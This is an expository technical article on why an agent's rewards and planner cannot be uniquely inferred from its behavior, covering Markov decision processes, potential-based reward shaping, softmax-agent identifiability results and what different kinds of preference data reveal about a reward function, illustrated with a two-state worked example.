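# Non-identifiability of rewards and planners from an agent's behavior or values

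## Background: policies, values, rewards and planners

An agent's behavior comes from what it wants, what it believes about the world, and how it turns both into action. The study of identifiability is about how far an observer can infer these causes from the behavior. In its purest form, the question is whether an observer who knew what an agent would do in every situation would also know what the agent wants.

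In general, an agent's behavior does not determine what it wants or how it decides. A person who walks to the bakery every morning may want the bread, may want the walk, or may go out of habit, wanting neither. The formal results establish which combinations of wants, beliefs and decision procedures fit a given pattern of behavior, and how large that set of combinations is.

How much this matters depends on the use. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an engineer who wants a robot to copy an expert does not need the expert's true motives, as long as the inferred ones help the robot do so. An economist who wants to predict behavior under new conditions usually needs more. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe an example from Denmark, which has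 long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied too little for past data to show what a cut would do, so a group of economists estimated the preferences of Danish car owners and computed how people with those preferences would respond to other tax rates.

### Markov decision processes

Most of the formal work uses the Markov decision process, which models an agent making a sequence of choices in a world that may respond partly by chance. At each step, the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The dynamics, T(s′ | s, a), give the probability that the next state is s′. The reward function, R(s, a), assigns each state and action a number that measures how good that step is in itself. Some authors let the reward depend on the next state as well. A reward k steps away counts γᵏ times as much as the same reward now, where the discount factor γ is a number between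 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much.

A policy, π(a | s), gives the agent's action in each state, or its probabilities over actions. In this setting, "everything an agent would do" means the complete policy.

The value function V gives the expected discounted reward from a state onwards, if the agent follows its policy:

V(s) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s]

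The Q-function gives the same quantity for an agent that first takes a particular action a and only then follows its policy. The two functions are linked by the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with the sum running over next states s′

An optimal agent takes an action with the highest Q-value in every state, so its V(s) is the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a.

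The right-hand side of the Bellman equation has two parts. R(s, a) is the step's terminal value, the value it has in itself. The discounted sum is its instrumental value, the value it has because of what it leads to. Inferring an agent's goals is difficult in large part because its choices depend on the total. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, call separating immediate from future rewards the fundamental challenge of the field.

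### A two-state example

An example world has two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "move". Staying always keeps the agent where it is, and moving always takes it to the other state. The agent receives a reward of 1 for staying at B and 0 for everything else. The discount factor is 0.9.

An agent that stays at B forever gets a total discounted reward of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. No policy can get more than 1 per step, so V(B) = 10. From A, the best plan is to move to B and stay there. The move gives no reward, and B has a value of 10 one step later, so Q(A, move) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and V(A) = 9. The other two Q-values follow from the Bellman equation.

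| State and action | Reward | Next state | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | A | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |
| A, move | 0 | B | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| B, stay | 1 | B | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| B, move | 0 | A | 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 |

The optimal policy is to move at A and stay at B. Moving from A has a value of 9, and all of it is instrumental.

An optimal agent's choices carry little information about how strongly it prefers one action to another. It would move at A just as reliably if staying were worth 8.99 instead of 8.1. Real people also vary in what they do in the same situation, which a strictly optimal policy cannot explain. Researchers therefore often work with a softmax agent, whose probability of taking an action grows with the exponential of the action's Q-value:

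π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/λ), with the sum running over all actions a′

The temperature λ sets how random the agent is. As λ falls towards zero, the agent becomes optimal, and as λ grows, its choices approach uniformly random. The formula uses "soft" Q-values, which satisfy the same Bellman equation except that the value of a state is λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ) instead of the largest Q-value. In the two-state world with λ = 1, the soft values are about 10.94 for A and 11.70 for B, and the agent moves at A with probability 0.67 and stays at B with probability 0.84.

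The formula has two interpretations. In econometrics, as Rawat and Rust explain, the agent always takes its best action, but its preferences include momentary shocks that the observer cannot see, so its choices look random to the observer. In machine learning, the agent receives a bonus for the entropy (the randomness) of its own policy, so it is also called an "entropy-regularized" agent. Rawat and Rust show that the choice probabilities are the same under both interpretations. The closely related Boltzmann-rational agent applies the exponential rule to the ordinary Q-values in the table, and it would move at A with probability 0.71 and stay at B with probability 0.87.

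### Planners and inverse reinforcement learning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define a planner p as a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, so p(R) = π. Optimal choice and softmax choice are two examples. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and all of its biases. It also contains any false beliefs about the dynamics, because the reward function is its only input.

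The same reward can lead to very different behavior under different planners. Given the reward in the two-state example, the optimal planner returns "move at A, stay at B". A greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, also returns "stay" at B. At A, however, both actions give a reward of 0, so the greedy planner could return either one, and an agent using it could remain at A forever.

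Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behavior, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that achieves high reward. An IRL method needs some assumption about the planner, and most methods assume that the agent is optimal or noisily optimal. These methods can be useful in practice despite the ambiguity. Researchers used 110 million trips from Google Maps to fit a 360-million-parameter model of travelers' route preferences, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published application of IRL.

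Control engineers posed the inverse problem first. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, looked for the criterion functions that lead to a given optimal policy and solved some simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, asked for all the performance measures under which a given control rule is optimal, and gave a complete analysis for linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic costs. Economists came to the problem separately. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, modeled how Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace an engine. This paper helped establish dynamic discrete choice, the branch of econometrics that infers preferences from sequences of choices, and by 1994 Rust had shown that such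 models are in general not identified. In machine learning, the problem dates from Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, who observed that it has no unique solution. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms. They also characterized the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and identified the size of that set, which they called degeneracy, as a key issue.

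### What "identifiable" means

The standard definition of identification comes from econometrics. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) calls two sets of preferences and other hidden parameters observationally equivalent if they lead to the same choice probabilities in every state. A model is identified if no two different sets are observationally equivalent, so the choice probabilities determine a single set.

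The discount factor shows how this can fail. Suppose an agent with γ = 0, which ignores future rewards, receives the Q-values in the table above as its immediate rewards: 9 for moving from A, 8.1 for staying there, and so on. It ranks the actions exactly as the patient agent does, and by the same margins, so no record of choices in that world could distinguish the two agents. According to Abbring and Daljord (2020), it is well known that choice data do not identify the discount factor without further restrictions, so empirical researchers usually fix it in advance.

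Often the data narrow down the reward without determining it uniquely. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) say that a data source determines the reward "up to" a set of transformations when every transformation in the set leaves the data unchanged and no other change to the reward does. The phrase also applies to other quantities. For a softmax agent with a known temperature λ, the log of the odds between two actions equals the difference between their soft Q-values, divided by λ. At A in the example, the odds of moving are about 2 to 1, which corresponds to a difference of 0.69. If both soft Q-values at A were 100 higher, the odds would stay the same. The policy therefore identifies the soft Q-values up to adding a constant in each state.

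This ambiguity differs from statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as data accumulate. If an observer sees the softmax agent at A 100 times and counts how often it moves, the estimate of the true probability, 0.67, has a standard error of about 0.05. After 10,000 visits, the error is ten times smaller. Cao and colleagues show that observing such an agent for long enough reveals both its policy and the dynamics of its world, provided that every state can be reached from every other. Even then, this information does not determine the reward. The two-state world has four rewards, one for each state and action, but the policy has only two free numbers, the probability of moving at A and the probability of staying at B, so even exact measurements of the policy leave the rewards undetermined. Armstrong and Mindermann set estimation aside by assuming that the observer knows the policy perfectly.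 The observer can then predict every action, so further observation adds no information.

### Three sources of ambiguity

One source of non-identifiability is that several reward functions can lead to the same policy, even when the observer knows the planner and the dynamics. An optimal agent in the two-state world would make the same choices if the reward for staying at B were 2 instead of 1. It would also make the same choices if the reward for staying at B remained 1 and moving from A earned a reward of 1 too. Both states would then have a value of 10, while staying at A and moving from B would each have a value of 9, so an observer could not tell from the agent's behavior that it was also rewarded for moving from A. A reward of 0 for everything fits too, since it makes every policy optimal. These changes preserve the policy in this world but might not in another, whereas a family of changes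 called potential shaping preserves optimal behavior whatever the dynamics.

Different combinations of reward and belief can also lead to the same values. Suppose an observer knew the agent's whole value function and Q-function, but not what the agent believes its actions do. In the example, Q(A, move) is 9 because the agent expects to arrive at B. Another agent mistakenly believes that moving from A leaves it at A. It expects a next state worth 9, which contributes 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 after discounting. If it also gets a reward of 0.9 for moving, its Q(A, move) is again 9. All other entries in the table are unchanged. The two agents assign identical values to every state and action, even though moving has purely instrumental value for the first agent, while a tenth of its value is terminal for the second.

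The remaining source of non-identifiability is the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner and a reward function a compatible pair if together they produce the observed policy, and many pairs can be compatible with one policy. One such pair is the optimal planner with a reward of 1 for staying at B. Another is a planner that always picks the action with the lowest expected total reward, with a reward of −1 for staying at B. Staying at B gives this agent the lowest reward, so it moves at A and stays at B. For any reward function and any policy, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Observing the agent in new environments can help distinguish between rewards if the observer knows that the agent is optimal. It does not help here, because the maximizing agent and the minimizing agent behave the same way in every environment.

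## Potential shaping: different rewards, same behavior

The best-known family of reward functions that lead to the same policy comes from reward shaping, a training technique. An agent learns slowly if its only reward comes at the end of a long task, so engineers often add smaller rewards along the way.

The extra rewards can backfire. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe how Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point. Klassen simplifies the problem to a short line of states. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and most steps towards the goal add a bonus of 3. A step forward with the bonus then gives 2 and a step back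 gives −1, so each round trip gives 1. Without discounting, going back and forth forever is worth more than reaching the goal. Deducting 3 for each step back fixes this, because a round trip then gives −2, as it did before the bonuses.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. Assign each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the following term to the reward for each step from s to s′:

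F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem states that the shaped reward has exactly the same optimal policies as the original one, whatever the potential and whatever the dynamics.

The proof starts from the Bellman equation for an optimal agent:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over actions a′

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then, on the right, add γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) to the reward and subtract the same amount from the future term. Since Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, it can move inside the maximum:

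Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = [R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))

The square bracket contains the expected shaped reward, so Q − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation for that reward. For γ below 1, the equation has only one solution, and the new Q-function therefore equals the old one minus Φ. Shaping shifts the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, which leaves the best actions unchanged, so the old and new rewards have the same optimal policies.

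The same result follows from adding up the extra rewards along a path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent cannot change where it starts. This holds for any path, so it holds for any policy. Klassen concludes that shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. A policy that was 0.5 below the optimum from some state is still 0.5 below it after shaping.

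Shaping therefore preserves the differences between the Q-values of the actions in each state, and so their ranking. It changes the value function to V − Φ, which can be any function of the state because Φ can be. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare potential shaping to gauge transformations in physics, which change the mathematical description of a system but nothing measurable.

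An observer who watches the whole learning process could still mistake a difference in agents' initial Q-values for a difference in their rewards. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with Q-values based on the potential. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and for a broad class of action-selection methods, their behavior is indistinguishable.

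### Shaping the two-state example

The table shows two ways of shaping the reward in the two-state world. One uses the agent's value function as the potential, so Φ(A) = 9 and Φ(B) = 10. The other uses an arbitrary potential, with Φ(A) = 100 and Φ(B) = 0. Each cell gives the reward, with the Q-value in parentheses.

| State and action | Original | Φ = V | Φ(A) = 100, Φ(B) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 (8.1) | −0.9 (−0.9) | −10 (−91.9) |
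| A, move | 0 (9) | 0 (0) | −100 (−91) |
| B, stay | 1 (10) | 0 (0) | 1 (10) |
| B, move | 0 (8.1) | −1.9 (−1.9) | 90 (8.1) |

In all three columns, moving is better than staying at A by 0.9, and staying is better than moving at B by 1.9.

With Φ = V, both states have a value of 0, so each Q-value equals the immediate reward. An agent that looks only one step ahead now behaves as the patient agent does. It no longer risks staying at A forever, because staying there now gives a reward of −0.9. The observer cannot tell whether the agent plans ahead and wants to stay at B, or considers only the immediate reward and dislikes both staying at A and leaving B. The first agent values moving from A only instrumentally, while the second has no instrumental values.

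The last column shows how misleading individual rewards can be. An optimal agent goes to B and stays there, even though the reward is −100 for moving from A to B and +90 for moving back, which seems to favor leaving B. If the agent left, it would gain 90, but then it would lose either 100 by returning or 10 for every step it stayed at A.

### Why other added terms are unsafe

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the environment, potential shaping is the only kind of addition guaranteed to preserve the best policy. Any other added term changes the best policy for some environment and some original reward. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant also preserves the best policy. This is consistent with the converse, which covers a fixed term added to any reward, because the amount that multiplying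 adds depends on the original reward.

A bonus of 1 for choosing "move" at A is an unsafe term, even though it leaves the optimal policy of the two-state world unchanged. Suppose the two actions at A swap effects, so that "stay" takes the agent to B and "move" leaves it at A. Under the original reward, the best plan is to choose "stay" at A and collect 1 per step at B, for a total value of 9. With the bonus, the agent does better by never going to B and choosing "move" at A forever, which earns 1 per step immediately, for a total value of 10.

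A similar construction works for any term that is not potential shaping. If the term adds different amounts of reward for two actions that lead to the same state, an environment that offers just those two actions is enough. Otherwise the term depends only on the states s and s′. Pick a reference state Z, and let −Φ(s) be the total discounted reward the term adds when an agent goes straight from s to Z and stays there. Since the term is not potential shaping, it must add something other than γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some step from s to s′. The total it adds for going from s to Z through s′ therefore differs from the total for going directly. Take an environment in which the agent must choose between these two routes, and an original reward that favors the route with the lower added total by half the difference. Adding the term reverses the agent's choice.

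Without discounting, the condition is that the added rewards must sum to zero over every path that returns to its starting state, according to course slides from Brown University (2024). The bonuses for the bicycle violated this condition.

Potential shaping is safe only if the added term is calculated from the state the agent actually reaches. The four numbers in the Φ = V column were calculated from the original dynamics. If the actions at A swapped effects but the numbers stayed the same, the agent would choose "move" and remain at A without penalty.

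### All the rewards that fit an optimal policy

The converse concerns additions to the reward that leave the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. When an observer knows the environment, the reward only has to fit the policy there, and many changes other than shaping preserve that fit. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives an exact condition for when a reward that depends only on the state makes a policy optimal.

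Label the actions so that the observed policy takes action 1 in every state. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action 1, Pₐ the matrix under another action a, and R and V lists with one entry per state. The value of following the policy satisfies V = R + γP₁V, so V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Lecture slides by Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the next step. The reward for being in a state is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it drops out of the comparison between actions. Action 1 is optimal if the states it leads to are, on average, at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to. In symbols, P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state. Substituting for V gives the condition:

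(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

Any constant reward, including zero everywhere, satisfies it because the left side is then zero. If a reward fits, so does every positive multiple of it, and the sum of two fitting rewards also fits.

Suppose the reward in the two-state world depended only on the state, with action 1 being whichever action leads to B. The condition then reduces to R(B) ≥ R(A), which half of all possible pairs of state rewards satisfy. These include the rewards of an agent that strongly prefers B, one that barely prefers it, and one that is indifferent.

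Ng and Russell dealt with this by adding criteria for a good answer. As Jordan Alexander explains in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), they looked for a reward that makes the observed actions better than the next-best ones by as wide a margin as possible, within a limit on the size of the rewards. They also penalized large rewards, so that most states end up with none. These criteria exclude the zero reward and produce a definite answer that a computer can find efficiently. However, the agent's behavior doesn't support these criteria, since an agent with weak preferences or many small ones would act the same way.

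### Softmax agents: one reward for every value function

Fewer rewards fit the behavior of a softmax agent, because its action probabilities also reflect the differences between its Q-values. If the reward were zero everywhere in the two-state world, the agent would choose both actions equally often, so an observer who sees it move from A two times out of three can rule that reward out.

Potential shaping, however, remains undetectable. Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026) adapts the earlier proof to soft Q-values. Shaping lowers every soft Q-value in state s by Φ(s), so the differences between them, and therefore the action probabilities, stay the same.

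Cao and colleagues found all the rewards that fit. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Their Theorem 1 states that exactly one reward function makes π the softmax agent's policy and v its soft value function:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

At most one such reward exists. The denominator of the softmax formula equals exp(V(s)/λ), so taking logarithms gives λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Replacing Q with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation and solving for the reward gives the formula, with V in place of v.

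It remains to show that the formula works for every v, including one chosen at random. With this reward, the immediate reward plus the discounted future value comes to λ log π(a | s) + v(s). The soft value of the state is then

λ log Σ exp((λ log π(a | s) + v(s))/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ π(a | s) = v(s)

because the probabilities sum to 1. So v satisfies the soft Bellman equation. To show that no other function does, Cao and colleagues consider the gap V − v between the true value function and v. The largest gap in any state can be at most γ times itself, so it cannot be positive. By the same reasoning, the smallest gap cannot be negative. The gap is therefore zero everywhere.

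In the two-state example with λ = 1, the agent's true soft values are v(A) = 10.94 and v(B) = 11.70. Choosing these values gives back the original reward, but any other pair of numbers gives a reward that explains the policy equally well.

Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With |S| states and |A| actions, the reward function has |S| × |A| numbers. The action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy has only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent numbers. That leaves |S| free numbers, the values v(s), one for each state. In a world with 100 states and 10 actions, the reward has 1,000 numbers, the policy has 900 independent ones, and 100 remain free.

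The terms containing v in the formula are potential shaping with Φ = −v. In a world with known dynamics, two rewards therefore produce the same softmax policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving this for dynamic discrete choice models in 2002, almost two decades before Cao and colleagues. For an optimal agent, shaping is only part of the ambiguity, because zero reward and the bonus for moving from A also fit its policy. If a second environment differs enough from the first, data from both can determine the softmax agent's reward up to an added constant.

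### The log-policy reward

The simplest choice is v = 0 everywhere, which leaves r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s). A reward of this form fits any softmax policy. In the two-state example, it gives −0.41 for moving from A, −1.09 for staying at A, −0.17 for staying at B and −1.86 for moving from B. Each action's reward depends only on how likely the agent is to take it, with more likely actions getting higher rewards, and both states have a value of zero.

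This is the softmax counterpart of shaping with Φ = V. As the temperature falls towards zero, λ log π approaches the rewards in the Φ = V column of the table, which are 0 and −0.9 at A, and 0 and −1.9 at B.

The log-policy reward exists for any policy that gives every action nonzero probability, even a policy that looks foolish. An observer with no independent knowledge of the reward therefore cannot refute the softmax model from a complete policy in a single environment. The log-policy reward also explains very little, since it only restates the behavior as preferences.

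Some widely used methods come close to assuming such a reward. Maximum-entropy IRL, in the form that Cao and colleagues discuss, assumes that the probability of a path grows with the exponential of its total reward. They point out that this amounts to treating the value function as constant, which tacitly assumes that the agent is myopic. Theorem 1 implies that a method can make this assumption and still reproduce the policy perfectly, but the reward it finds may combine what the agent wants with what the agent expects to happen later.

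### General state and action spaces

Theorem 1 covers worlds with finitely many states and actions, but a car's position and steering angle vary continuously. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces, for tasks that last a fixed number of steps. Two bounded rewards lead to the same softmax policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping. The potential may change from one step to the next, but it must be zero after the last step. This leaves a free function of the state at every step, rather than one free number per state. The log-policy reward also carries over, with a probability density replacing the probabilities.

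An observer who sees only the paths the agent takes from a given distribution of starting states faces an additional ambiguity, because the reward can take any bounded values on combinations of states and actions that have zero probability of occurring.

More demonstrations do not reduce either ambiguity. For rewards that are weighted sums of known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that the squared error in the weights shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. But their error measure does not count changes to the weights that leave the agent's behavior the same. If a change amounts to potential shaping, the function that the method minimizes keeps the same value, however large n is.

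## How much each kind of data leaves open about the reward

A softmax agent's policy leaves one free number in the reward for each state. Some other kinds of data leave more open, and some leave less. An observer might know the agent's Q-function, see only the paths it takes, or ask it which of two paths it prefers. Skalse and colleagues developed a framework for comparing such sources and worked out what each one leaves open when the observer has unlimited data, knows the dynamics, and knows exactly how the reward produces the data.

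### Sorting rewards into groups

The framework treats a data source as a function f from rewards to data. For example, f could map a reward function to its optimal policy. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂), which means no amount of such data could distinguish them. A learning method that fits the data perfectly may therefore return any reward in the same group as the true one.

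An application also sorts rewards into groups. Let g be the function that computes whatever the observer needs, such as a policy for a robot. If g gives the same result for two rewards, it does no harm to confuse them. The data therefore suffice if every group of f lies inside a single group of g:

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all R₁ and R₂

When this holds, f is "no more ambiguous" than g. For example, in the two-state world, a softmax agent's policy is enough to determine the optimal policy, because rewards with the same softmax policy differ only by potential shaping, which preserves the optimal policy. But the optimal policy is not enough to determine the softmax policy, since rewards of 1 and 2 for staying at B have the same optimal policy but different softmax policies.

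The same relation ranks data sources against each other and explains why anything computed from an ambiguous source is at least as ambiguous. Suppose some function h computes g from f, so that g(R) = h(f(R)). If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then h receives the same input in both cases and must return the same output. So g cannot distinguish rewards that f does not, and it may lose some of the distinctions f makes. A Boltzmann-rational policy, for instance, depends on the reward only through the Q-function, so it contains no information about the reward that the Q-function lacks. If the Q-function is too ambiguous for some purpose, so is every policy computed from it, whatever learning algorithm is used.

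### Changes that the data may not reveal

Potential shaping is one kind of change that can go undetected. Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the next state as well, R(s, a, s′), which makes room for another. Redistribution over next states changes the rewards for the possible results of an action but keeps their average the same:

Σ T(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′) for every s and a

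Suppose that moving from A worked only 80% of the time and otherwise left the agent at A. A reward of 0 whether the move succeeds or fails has the same average as a reward of 1 for success and −4 for failure, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. The two rewards therefore give identical Q-values, although only the second penalizes failure. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, it cannot differ between success and failure, and the Q-function determines it completely. In the original two-state world, for example, R(A, move) = 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0.

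An optimality-preserving transformation is much more permissive. It assigns each state a new value Ψ(s) and allows any reward under which the originally optimal actions achieve that value and all other actions fall short of it:

Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s), with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁

In the two-state world, Ψ(A) and Ψ(B) can be any numbers. They fix the rewards of the optimal actions, so moving from A earns Ψ(A) − 0.9Ψ(B) and staying at B earns 0.1Ψ(B). The other two rewards have only upper limits. Staying at A must earn less than 0.1Ψ(A), and moving from B must earn less than Ψ(B) − 0.9Ψ(A).

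This definition excludes a reward of zero everywhere, which would make every action optimal. Skalse and colleagues assume that the agent takes every optimal action at least some of the time, so an observer can infer that the actions it never takes are worse. They also assume that the probabilities it assigns to equally good actions carry no information. Otherwise, an agent could in principle encode its whole reward function in the decimals of a single probability.

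Masking and positive scaling are two simpler changes to the reward. Masking lets the reward take any values on certain steps, such as impossible ones or those the agent can never reach from its starting states. Positive scaling multiplies all rewards by the same positive constant.

### What each source leaves open

The table below lists the results. A trajectory is an infinite path from one of the agent's starting states, and a fragment is a finite path that may begin in any state. The return of either is its total discounted reward. A lottery offers several trajectories with given probabilities. The last column shows whether the data are enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment, from the same starting states.

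| What the observer knows | Changes to the reward that remain undetected | Enough for an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-function | Redistribution | Yes |
| Softmax or Boltzmann-rational policy | Redistribution, potential shaping | Yes |
| Trajectories of such an agent | The same, and masking of unreachable steps | Yes |
| Optimal policy | Optimality-preserving transformations | Yes |
| Trajectories of an optimal agent | The same, with almost no limits in states the agent never visits | Yes |
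| Exact returns of fragments | Masking of impossible steps | Yes |
| Exact returns of trajectories | Shaping with Φ = 0 at every starting state, masking of unreachable steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Masking of impossible steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories | Shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, masking of unreachable steps | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling, masking of impossible steps; in some worlds, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and which of them are zero | Not always |
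| Noiseless comparisons of trajectories | At least positive scaling, shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and masking of unreachable steps | Not always |
| Choices between lotteries | Positive scaling, shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, masking of unreachable steps | Yes |

The restrictions on Φ arise because shaping changes the return of a trajectory from s₀ by −Φ(s₀). This change is visible in exact returns unless Φ(s₀) is zero, but comparing two trajectories can reveal it only if Φ(s₀) differs between them.

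Even exact returns can leave the reward ambiguous. Suppose the agent in the two-state world always starts at A, and the potential is Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10. The shaped reward is 9 for moving to B, 0 for staying there and −10 for leaving. Every trajectory has the same return under this reward as under the original, so an observer who knew all the returns could not tell whether the agent values being at B or getting there. The return of a one-step fragment in which the agent stays at B would distinguish the two, because it is 1 under the original reward and 0 under the shaped one.

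An optimal agent's trajectories leave the reward more ambiguous than almost any other source of data. If the agent starts at B, it stays there, and the observer learns almost nothing about A. Staying at A could even earn 100 per step, making A worth 1,000, as long as the reward for leaving B was below −890. These trajectories are still enough to find an optimal policy from B.

Skalse and colleagues note that practical algorithms often fail to find an optimal policy, so it can matter how the reward ranks the other policies. They left open which changes to the reward preserve the whole ranking, and Skalse and Abate later proved that two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by redistribution, potential shaping and positive scaling. A softmax policy therefore determines the ranking, but an optimal policy generally does not, except in a world with one state and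 two actions. For example, adding a reward of 1 for moving from A leaves the optimal policy of the two-state world unchanged. Under the original reward, moving back and forth forever from A and staying put there are both worth 0. After the addition, moving back and forth is worth about 5.3, while staying put is still worth 0.

### Why noisy comparisons reveal more

It may seem surprising that comparisons with errors in them identify the reward better than perfect ones. The result depends on the standard model of the errors, known as the Boltzmann or Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers fragment 2 to fragment 1 with probability

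P = exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns and β measures how reliable the person is. Errors are common when the returns are close and rare when they are far apart, so the error rate shows the size of the difference. To find the reward for a single step, the observer can compare that step with an empty fragment, which has a return of 0. Solving for the reward gives

R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) log(P/(1 − P))

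With β = 1, a person who values staying at B at 1 prefers that step to nothing 73% of the time. If they valued it at 2, they would prefer it 88% of the time. A person who never made mistakes would prefer it 100% of the time in both cases.

The missing information can change which policy is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example of an agent choosing between a safe action, with a reward of 0, and a risky one that either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal probability. Suppose the win is worth either 5 or 20. Noiseless comparisons of the outcomes are the same in both cases, since winning is better than the safe outcome, which is better than losing. But the risky action has an expected reward of −2.5 if the win is worth 5 and +5 if it is worth 20. If the comparisons are noisy, with β = 0.1, the person prefers the win to the safe outcome 62%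 of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so the observer can tell which action is better.

Noiseless choices can also reveal strength of preference if the options are rich enough. Offering the person the risky action itself, rather than its outcomes, would distinguish the two cases, which is why choices between lotteries suffice for finding an optimal policy. Fragments of different lengths sometimes help too. Suppose one action earns 1, another earns 1.9, and γ = 0.9. Taking the first action twice earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, the same as taking the second once, so the person is indifferent between the two options, and that indifference reveals the exact ratio of the rewards.

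The advantage of noise also depends on having enough data to measure the error rates. With β = 1, a person would choose getting nothing over winning 20 only about once in 485 million comparisons, so they would look noiseless in any realistic dataset.

### When the noise model is wrong

The formula for recovering the reward works only for Boltzmann noise with a known β. Getting β wrong only rescales the reward, but assuming the wrong noise distribution can change the relative sizes of rewards. Suppose a bet gives a reward of 32 with probability 1/4 and −10 with probability 3/4, so its expected reward is 0.5. A person with β = 0.2 would choose the win over nothing 99.8% of the time, and nothing over the loss 88.1% of the time. An observer who assumed normally distributed noise would infer that the win is about 2.5 times as large as the loss, instead of 3.2 times, and would wrongly reject the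 bet.

Two methods avoid relying on the exact shape of the noise, but they also discard the information about preference strength that made noisy comparisons so useful. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes a method that treats preferences as noiseless and finds a reward by linear programming. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) does not try to recover the numerical reward, which it calls difficult or even impossible when the relation between returns and choice probabilities is unknown. Its algorithm estimates only which of two options is better, and uses a majority vote to decide how to improve the policy.

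Errors may also reflect how carefully people compare the options. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparison probabilities alone cannot separate reward from attention and default choices. If people choose one option 73% of the time, the reward difference could be 1 with full attention or 2 with half the attention. If attention can vary from pair to pair, neither more comparisons of the same kind nor a larger model helps.

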